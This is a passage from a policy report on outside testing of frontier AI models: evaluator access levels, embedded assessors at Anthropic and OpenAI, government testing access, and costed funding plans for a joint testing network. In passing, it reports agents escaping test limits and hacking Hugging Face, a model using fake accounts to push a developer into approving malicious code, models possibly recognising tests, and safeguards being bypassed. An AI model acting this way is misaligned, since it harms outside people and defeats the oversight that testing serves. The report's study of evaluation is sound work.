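| Programming interface | How the model responds to thousands of prompts | Abilities the model refuses to show |
| Interface with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | Problems that arose during training |
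| Internal records | Incidents, training history and the company's own test results | Anything the company did not record or hand over |
| Staff-like presence | What employees know, and whether the company follows its own rules | Whatever the company puts off limits |
| Downloadable weights | Almost anything about the model itself | The company's monitoring and training records |

A programming interface lets a tester's software send prompts to the model with fewer of the instructions and filters that a company adds to its public product. If a health ministry finds that a product gives dangerous advice in Hausa, testing the model through the interface can help locate the fault.

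Access to the product or the interface is not enough to measure a model's dangerous abilities, because the model may refuse the test tasks. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses half of all requests, whatever their difficulty. It will score about 30 with its safeguards in place and 60 without them.

Testing is also more useful before release, because an evaluator who has to wait for the public release gets the model on the same day as everyone else, including criminals. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company began supporting outside tests of early checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model, with the launch of GPT-4.

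Some dangers arise even earlier. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a committee chair, recounts that in July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model could not have caught this, and that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and was preparing to place its own staff inside companies, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but it is right that testing the final model would have come too late.

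Models that recognise tests are another reason for evaluators to seek deeper access. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was the most aggressive that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised the tests. More tests of the same kind would not settle this, but training records might help.

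METR, a non-profit evaluator, has had this deeper kind of access. When reviewing an Anthropic risk report, it read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluator access to its most capable internal model and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

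A country without a frontier lab doesn't need its own people inside frontier AI companies. Ordinary access is enough for most language tests and purchasing advice. To warn of severe risks, evaluators need access to a model with its safeguards removed, preferably before release. One competent team can examine a company's internal conduct on everyone's behalf, but only if it can publish what it finds.

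### The 2026 agreements with outside evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access" for outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says the six evaluators have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and quotes the terms of publication.

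OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, have published the most detail about their terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
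| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| What it may publish | Its own assessments, with no company veto | Two reports, including questions it could not assess | A report on released models only |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model design | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

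All three evaluators may tell readers about the effect of redactions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will also list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Transluce will give the unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's managers will see all the evidence.

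Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this rule and the plans for the other two assessors, METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work.

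OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

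Anthropic's written terms are better, but redactions have already caused a dispute. Three weeks after the company announced its narrow categories, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under a broader rule that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

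A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version. The company's head for Britain and Ireland refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She said the missing material could help competing developers, and accepted that its absence makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

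Heavy redaction was likely in this report because it concerned how fast Anthropic was improving its own models. In METR's earlier exercise with four companies, few redactions mattered to its conclusions. A country that wants to know whether a model can attack its banks does not need a company's training secrets, so its requests should be easier to grant.

Access is less secure than the right to publish. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR's main protection is that it could tell the public if Anthropic ended its access, which would embarrass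 the company but would not restore the access.

### How governments gained and lost access

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Anthropic does not seem to have published a list of the governments that could test it. The record of government testing is clearer for the models that followed.

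Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to halt foreign access to both under an export control directive that gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). Chow (2026) writes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

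Britain's institute tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. Later in September it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), an American official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies".

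Britain lobbied against this and announced on 12 October that its institute would keep its early access. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In December, the institute was still testing the most capable models before their release, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

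Britain's access therefore depends on the companies' consent and American tolerance, not on law. The American institute also seems to rely largely on agreements. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with both institutes, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to American reviews before release. Even without a legal right to test, the US government has more leverage than Britain's because it can use export controls to decide which foreigners get a model.

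The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, appoint independent experts to do the work, and fine a company that refuses. The Commission's claim to access therefore does not depend on a company's goodwill, though it would still have to enforce that claim against firms based abroad.

Britain lost access to an important model even though it is a close American ally and coordinates NAAIMES, to which the United States also belongs. It also has what Bloomberg calls the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. A joint body serving Kenya or Malawi would have less influence in Washington, so it should plan for interruptions from the start.

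### What open-weight models allow

Once a tester has downloaded an open-weight model, no company or government can easily take it back. Evaluators can remove its safeguards, study its internal workings, and train it further to see what a determined criminal could turn it into. They can also rerun the same version years later, which is harder through a company's interface because companies update and retire their models. Open weights do not supply the expertise evaluators need, however. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

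The best open-weight models are some months behind the closed ones. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its own V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. That estimate is for general performance, and the gap could be larger or smaller for hacking or answering in Swahili.

That gap gives countries worried about severe misuse useful warning time. Suppose a joint body tests a closed model a month before its release and finds that it can break into common banking software. If an open model with the same ability appears five months after the release, banks would have had six months to repair their systems before anyone could run such a model without a company monitoring its use. A body that tested only open models would discover the danger when criminals could already download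 the model.

Open-weight models are excellent for training evaluators and developing tests, and many products a ministry might buy will use them. But testing open-weight models cannot give early warning of what the best closed models can do.

### What a joint body could bargain with

Governments could put the same testing clause in all their AI contracts. Suppose thirty countries each spend $2 million a year on AI for clinics and schools. A company can easily ignore one of them, but it would be more reluctant to lose $60 million. The clause could require access to the product and its programming interface before purchase and after every major update. This would require no new laws and cost the companies little. The clause would be much less useful for testing unreleased models, because even $60 million is a small sum to the largest labs and an American export order would override the contract.

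A threat to keep a company out of the market altogether would be less credible. The country's own users would suffer first, and its government might face threats of tariffs, as the EU has. In June the US government showed it was willing to cut off foreign customers itself, so their threat to leave might not sway it much.

A legal duty to provide test access is likely to last longer than a voluntary commitment. In September the chair of the Commons science committee asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. Small countries could pass identical laws that require test access and name the joint body as their evaluator, so that a company would face one set of requests instead of thirty. But these laws would be hard to enforce against a company with no local office, and the company might withdraw its product. The joint body could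 also offer its services to the Commission as an independent expert, but confidentiality rules might then prevent it from telling its other members what it found.

At first, the body's most useful bargaining tool would probably be its ability to test models in dozens of languages. Companies need native speakers and local cases to find failures in those languages, and few can assemble them as easily as a network of governments. The body could report serious failures privately, give the company a fixed period to repair them and then publish. In return, it could ask for early access through the programming interface. However, it might soften its reports to keep that access, much as CGIAR's centres adjusted their research to win grants. It should therefore publish every refusal and withdrawal of access, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI.

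### Security objections to wider access

Each additional tester is another possible source of a leak. If ten national institutes each had a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 18 per cent. A single shared team with the same precautions would keep the risk at 2 per cent. This is a reason to limit the number of sites that handle models without safeguards, and to prefer a joint body to thirty separate ones.

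Testing can also do harm directly. XenoSpectrum reports that during a British evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. If this can happen at the best-funded government institute, a new body with less experience should expect similar accidents. It would need to keep its most dangerous tests off the open internet and have a plan for warning outsiders if something escapes.

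Restricting access also creates security risks. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports the objection that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage. A bank in Nairobi may face attackers who use a powerful model, whether stolen, open-weight or rented under a false name, while its own security staff cannot find out what such a model can do. This is a good reason to give defenders test results and help with repairs, but it does not require giving every government a model without safeguards.

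The level of access should therefore depend on the task. Every member could use the public product and programming interface for language and purchasing tests. A small vetted team could test models without safeguards at one secure site, while the weights stayed on the company's computers, and send members warnings that leave out details an attacker could use. The drawback is that the company would learn what the team was testing, but it would have less reason to refuse access.

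These precautions deal with leaks and accidents, but they would not satisfy an American government that wants to review American models first because they are American. That government might object more strongly if the body's members included countries close to China. A written agreement with Washington and the companies could at least set a maximum delay for such reviews and require notice before access ends.

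## Joint funding for AI safety research: existing funds, proposals and a costed example

Even evaluators with full access to a model need salaries and computing power. NAAIMES has no common fund to pay for either, but three of its members, Britain, Canada and Australia, support a joint research fund called the Alignment Project. The fund pays for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, rather than for a shared testing service. Like CGIAR, it pools money from governments and foundations, but AI companies also contribute.

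### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the fund in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was more than Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent on technical alignment work the year before (about $12 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million.

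Its other backers include two British research agencies, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, several investors, and the companies Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits. For-profit applicants may receive venture capital instead of a grant, with the investor taking a stake in the company.

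The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. The funded projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

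Researchers anywhere could apply to the Alignment Project, but the rules favoured teams that were already well equipped. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) rules out spending on training, because teams should already have the skills they need. It also rules out equipment mainly for use after the project. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears. A university in Malawi would therefore need trained researchers and enough cash to pay them until the first grant payment arrived. These rules are reasonable for getting results quickly from public money, but a network meant to build up testing in poorer countries would need to fund training and lasting equipment, and to pay at least some of the money in advance.

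Some of the research could still help such countries. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is adapting rare-event statistics to measure failures too unlikely for ordinary testing to find. A health ministry that gets 50 safe answers from a chatbot could still have missed such failures. Recipients own the intellectual property they produce, but the fund gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, so it could give a test method to any government that wanted it.

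The fund announced its first grants less than seven months after its launch, but it has not kept up that pace. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later announced that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The first-round projects were meant to last from four months to two years, so some teams could finish with no obvious place to apply for more funding. CGIAR's centres had the same difficulty with annual pledges, but they could rely on permanent staff and buildings.

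### Who chooses the projects

The British institute has the most influence at the start. Its researchers review short proposals for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. They then spend about a month helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans. A separate panel assesses the full applications, and a selection board decides. The researcher who helped an applicant cannot sit on the panel, which reduces the risk of favouritism.

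Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria before the final decision, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A funder interested only in cybersecurity, for example, could support the cybersecurity proposals and leave the rest to others.

Canada's contribution was an offer from CIFAR of up to C$1 million specifically for Canadian research (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists the four projects CIFAR chose, all at Canadian universities. Each gets C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. Renewing all four would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so Canada would have to add money or drop at least two after the first year.

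CGIAR would classify money with this condition as earmarked. The arrangement is still better than a purely national grant, because Canadian proposals must compete under common standards and the researchers get computing power and advice from the wider fund. The timing is also better than in CGIAR's Challenge Programs, where donors announced large sums before the scientific review had finished.

A good review process can still leave gaps in what the fund supports. A proposal to replace leaked test questions, for example, would score badly for originality, and the fund requires proposals to pass all five criteria.

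The fund also has to manage conflicts of interest in a small field. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, received one of the grants, and Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board. The advisers guide research priorities, and the selection process is separate. The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. A testing network would probably face the same problem, since few people know enough to review the work and many of them would want to do the work themselves.

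### AI companies as funders

OpenAI is giving the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the £12 million added to it in February 2026. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only allows the fund to support more projects that have already passed review.

This is plausible for the first round, because OpenAI announced its grant five months after applications closed. But the fund's rules would let OpenAI score proposals in a later round. The institute also told applicants that restrictions on publication would depend on who was paying, and advised them to check with the funder before releasing results. A researcher with a government grant might be free to publish a finding that an investor would want to keep private.

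Company money is less of a problem in alignment research than it would be in testing. OpenAI gains when researchers find a better way to control AI systems, because it can use the method whoever invents it. A testing network, by contrast, might report that OpenAI's newest model gives dangerous advice in Hausa. The Alignment Project's success in raising money from companies is therefore weak evidence that they would pay for tests of their own products.

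The companies already have another joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, which philanthropies also back. It gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One recipient, Apollo Research, now has staff assessing models inside OpenAI. Apollo may be entirely fair, but evaluators will find it hard to avoid indirect support from the companies they assess when so few others fund the work.

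A testing network would need computing credits and access to models. It could accept both from companies and publish the terms, but it would be wiser to refuse their money for permanent staff. If it did accept money, it should keep each company's share small enough that the network could keep operating if that company withdrew.

### Proposals for larger joint bodies

Most proposals for joint AI research are modelled on physics research rather than agricultural research. In 2023, Ho and colleagues described an AI Safety Project that would bring leading researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. They compared it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They worried that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models, so they suggested dual appointments, which would let researchers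 join without leaving their employers. This would keep expertise inside the companies, but some of the project's staff would then be paid mainly by a firm whose models they studied.

A 2022 white paper from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute, which the United States would lead in partnership with like-minded countries. American leadership might secure money and access more quickly than a broad coalition could. But most countries without frontier labs would probably be able to read the institute's research without having a vote in how it was run. The host government could also still give its own reviewers first access to new models, as it did in 2026.

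European plans for a "CERN for AI" usually address a different problem, Europe's dependence on foreign technology. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison to describe a plan to put €20 billion into very large computing centres. European researchers and companies would gain most. If the plan produced a leading European model, governments elsewhere would have another supplier to choose from and another system to test.

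CERN suits physics because its members need a machine that none of them could afford alone and that thousands of scientists can use for decades. AI testing has fewer reasons to be centralized. Computer chips become outdated much faster than an accelerator tunnel, and most people who can judge an answer in Khmer live in Cambodia. A testing body also has to ask companies for their models, whereas CERN can make its own particles. A central laboratory like CERN is best suited to a small, secure team testing the most dangerous abilities, and least suited to language testing and advice on government purchases.

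CERN's funding model is more worth copying than its single site. Member states pay in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote in the council. A rich member therefore cannot earmark its share or buy more votes. CGIAR's founders avoided quotas partly because donors wanted to remain free to choose. A testing network that adopted CERN's model would have steadier funding, but fewer countries might join.

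The United Nations has considered a fund aimed more directly at poorer countries. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund that would provide shared computing power and tools for testing and benchmarking. The secretary-general then issued a report on voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025). Poorer countries would have a better claim to a say in a UN fund than in one run by a group of rich countries. But a voluntary fund would depend on donors, who could restrict their gifts to particular countries or projects unless the fund's rules forbade it.

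The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, wants a global system for AI safety centred on the UN. It takes lessons from the international agencies for nuclear energy, climate science, trade and health. The nuclear agency, for example, combines inspections with technical help. These bodies are useful models for enforcing rules, reviewing evidence and settling disputes, but building a shared set of tests and helping national teams to use it is different work. CGIAR has done similar work in agriculture for half a century, but the AI Safety Project, the European plans and the UN-centred system are not modelled on it.

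Philanthropists could start a testing network before governments reach an agreement. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, and suggested that such countries could act as independent evaluators. Most of its grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Funding on that scale could pay for a design, a legal agreement and a trial with a few countries, but not for years of testing. The foundations behind CGIAR's first centres ran short of money within a decade, so before a trial begins, the foundation paying for it should ask governments who will take over if it succeeds.

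### What a small network would cost

Britain's AI Security Institute received $65 million in 2025 and has recruited more than 100 technical staff, which works out at about $650,000 for each technical post. The budget and staff count may come from different dates. The amount per post is much more than a salary because the budget also covers computing power, managers, offices and grants to outside researchers. A network that gave no grants and worked from a cheaper city might need only $400,000 a post.

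At the British rate, $25 million a year would support a core team of about 38 technical staff, or 62 at $400,000 each. The budget below is for a hypothetical network serving thirty countries with $60 million a year in total. It uses the British rate and takes the size of its research grants from the Alignment Project. The other unit costs are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
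| Core team, including its computing, offices and test upkeep | About 38 technical posts at $650,000 | 25.0 |
| National evaluators | 4 people in each of 30 countries at $100,000 | 12.0 |
| Local language and sector tests | 60 projects at $120,000, about the size of Canada's grants | 7.2 |
| Larger joint studies | 13 at $600,000, the Alignment Project's average | 7.8 |
| Computing and model fees for members | $200,000 for each of 30 countries | 6.0 |
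| Training and secondments | About $17,000 for each national evaluator | 2.0 |
| Total | | 60.0 |

The total is slightly less than Britain's institute alone received, and about a quarter of what the American, British, EU and Canadian bodies together received in 2025. Split equally, it would cost each of the thirty countries $2 million a year, as much as India's entire initial allocation to AI trust and safety. The poorest members could not pay that, so richer countries would have to provide most of the money.

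The cost of the core team is the least certain item. If the British rate is too low for a new body that must build a secure site, the network would have to employ fewer people or take money from its members' programmes. The cost of a national evaluator also varies widely, so the average of $100,000 may be generous in one capital and too little in another where banks and technology companies hire the same people.

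Only the core team has to operate every year. It keeps the test questions secret, repairs faulty tests, checks members' results and negotiates access with companies. All thirty countries would lose their shared tests if the core team broke up, whereas a language project that starts six months late delays only one country.

### When a third of the money disappears

New pooled contributions to CGIAR fell by a third between its budgets for 2025 and 2026, and funders had earmarked 46 per cent of what remained. If the same thing happened to this network, its income would fall from $60 million to $40 million, and only $21.6 million of that would be unearmarked. The core team costs $25 million, so the network could not pay for it, even though its total income would be $15 million more than the team costs.

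The missing $3.4 million equals about five technical posts at the British rate. Even if the network cut those posts, it would have no unearmarked money for anything else. It would have $18.4 million for projects that funders had chosen, such as a study of election misinformation or a set of Kiswahili prompts, but fewer people to maintain the software and check the results. Without earmarks, the same $40 million would pay for the whole core team and leave $15 million for other work.

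The damage also depends on which funders leave. The next table assumes the same earmarked share before the cut.

| Where the $20 million cut falls | Free money left, $ million | Earmarked money left, $ million | Missing from the core, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 32.4 | 27.6 | 0 |
| Equally on both kinds | 21.6 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Only on free money | 12.4 | 27.6 | 12.6 |
| Only on earmarked money | 32.4 | 7.6 | 0 |

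If the most generous funders withdraw, the network loses half its core budget. A network can therefore be most vulnerable to losing the funders that give it money without conditions.

In a normal year the network would have $7.4 million more in unearmarked funding than its core team costs. No single funder should give more than that amount unearmarked, about 12 per cent of the budget, because its departure alone would then leave the core short. OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project's funding is a fifth, which would be $12 million here. If a company gave that much unearmarked and then withdrew over a bad test result, the core would be $4.6 million short. Staff would be aware of this risk even if the company never threatened to leave.

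Such a limit would be awkward at the start, when one government might be willing to pay half the cost. The network could accept the larger sum but put the excess into reserves, so that it would not hire permanent staff with money that one government controlled.

### A levy on earmarked grants

The network could fund its core team by taking a percentage of every earmarked grant. To raise the missing $3.4 million from $18.4 million of grants, it would need a levy of about 18.5 per cent. CGIAR's 2 per cent levy would raise less than $0.4 million.

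Funders would give up control of nearly a fifth of each grant. If a foundation gave $1 million for tests of medical chatbots, $815,000 would go to those tests. The foundation could fairly object that it had not agreed to support the whole network. It could also avoid the levy by paying a university directly. If funders withdrew a quarter of the earmarked money for this reason, the network would have to raise the levy on the remaining grants to about 25 per cent, which would give more funders a reason to leave.

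A lower levy that began early would work better. In a normal year, a 10 per cent levy on $27.6 million of earmarked grants would raise $2.8 million. Saving this for three years would give the network a reserve of $8.3 million. After the fall, the levy would still raise $1.8 million a year, and the reserve could cover the remaining $1.6 million a year for about five years. Funders would lose half as much control over each grant as under the emergency levy, and they would know the rate before they joined.

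They would have to let the network hold money it did not yet need, which they may find harder to accept than the levy. A finance ministry could see $8.3 million in the bank as proof that the network could manage with less. The founding agreement should therefore limit the reserve to a fixed sum and state when the network may use it.

Funders have accepted similar charges. The Alignment Project, for example, lets recipients include a share of rent, administration and computer systems in a project's cost, as long as these support the work. A testing network could likewise include a share of the upkeep of its shared tests in the cost of every study that uses them. The charge would be easier to defend if the network published its costs for each kind of study.

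### Five-year pledges

Funders could instead promise the core team's $25 million for five years at a time, without earmarks. The promises should end in different years, because one bad round of pledging could close the network if they all ended together. If a fifth of them ended each year, only $5 million would be up for renewal at any time.

Suppose funding falls by a third and stays there. Each year funders renew only two-thirds of the pledges that expire, while the network's other free income drops at once from $7.4 million to $4.9 million. Its total free money would be $28.3 million in the first year, $26.6 million in the second and $24.9 million in the third. That would fully fund the core team for two years and almost fully fund it in the third. By the fifth year free money would be down to $21.6 million, the level it would have fallen to immediately without multi-year pledges.

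The pledges would give the network more than two years to find new funders or shrink in an orderly way, though they would not replace lost money. That time could also help it keep specialists, who may stay through a funding crisis if their salaries are guaranteed for two years but will probably start looking for other jobs months before a contract ends.

Pledges and a levy complement each other, because pledges are most useful early in a crisis. In the fourth year the core would be $1.7 million short, which a 10 per cent levy would cover even if the network had saved nothing. In the fifth year the levy would cover just over half the gap.

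Inflation would reduce the value of a fixed pledge. At 3 per cent a year, $25 million in the fifth year would buy only what $22.2 million bought in the first, so the core would be $2.8 million short in first-year prices even if every funder stayed. Pledges should therefore rise with prices, though this would be a larger and less certain commitment for a finance ministry.

Long pledges would prevent funders from leaving quickly or moving their money to a new priority. That freedom also has some value to the public, since it lets a government stop paying for bad work. CGIAR's gap-filling rule made it hard for the World Bank to withdraw from a weak centre, and long pledges could protect a weak testing team in the same way. One remedy is an independent review in the third year. Funders could withdraw if the reviewers published a finding of serious failure, but not simply because they disliked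 a test result.

### An endowment

An endowment that paid out 4 per cent a year would need $625 million to cover the core team's annual $25 million, which is more than ten times the network's whole annual budget. Four per cent is the top of the range that CGIAR's working group expected. At 3 per cent the network would need $833 million, and at 2 per cent $1.25 billion. Germany, the United States and the other donors to the Crop Trust, which supports seed collections, have paid in about half of $625 million.

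A new network could not realistically save $625 million from its own income. If it set aside $10 million a year and reinvested a 4 per cent return, it would need about 32 years. It would also spend a sixth less on testing during those years, when its members would most need to learn how to do it.

A smaller endowment could protect part of the core. An endowment of $85 million would cover only the $3.4 million gap, and one of about $163 million would fund ten technical posts. Those ten staff could keep the questions secure and the software working through a crisis, even if all other testing stopped.

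Donors would give up more control here than under a levy or a pledge. Once they had paid, they could not take the money back or change its purpose, and trustees would decide how to use it. A donor might try to recover some influence by choosing the trustees, so the rules for appointing them would matter as much as the size of the fund. If half the trustees came from countries without frontier labs, those countries would have a say regardless of what they could pay each year.

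A permanent fund is also less clearly suited to AI testing than to seed storage, because a genebank will still need cold rooms in fifty years, but nobody knows what AI testing will look like in ten. The network could instead raise a fund to spend over a fixed period. With the same 4 per cent return, $203 million would pay for the core team for ten years and $278 million for fifteen. A ten-year fund would cost about a third as much as a permanent one, and its donors could decide near the end whether the network deserved another.
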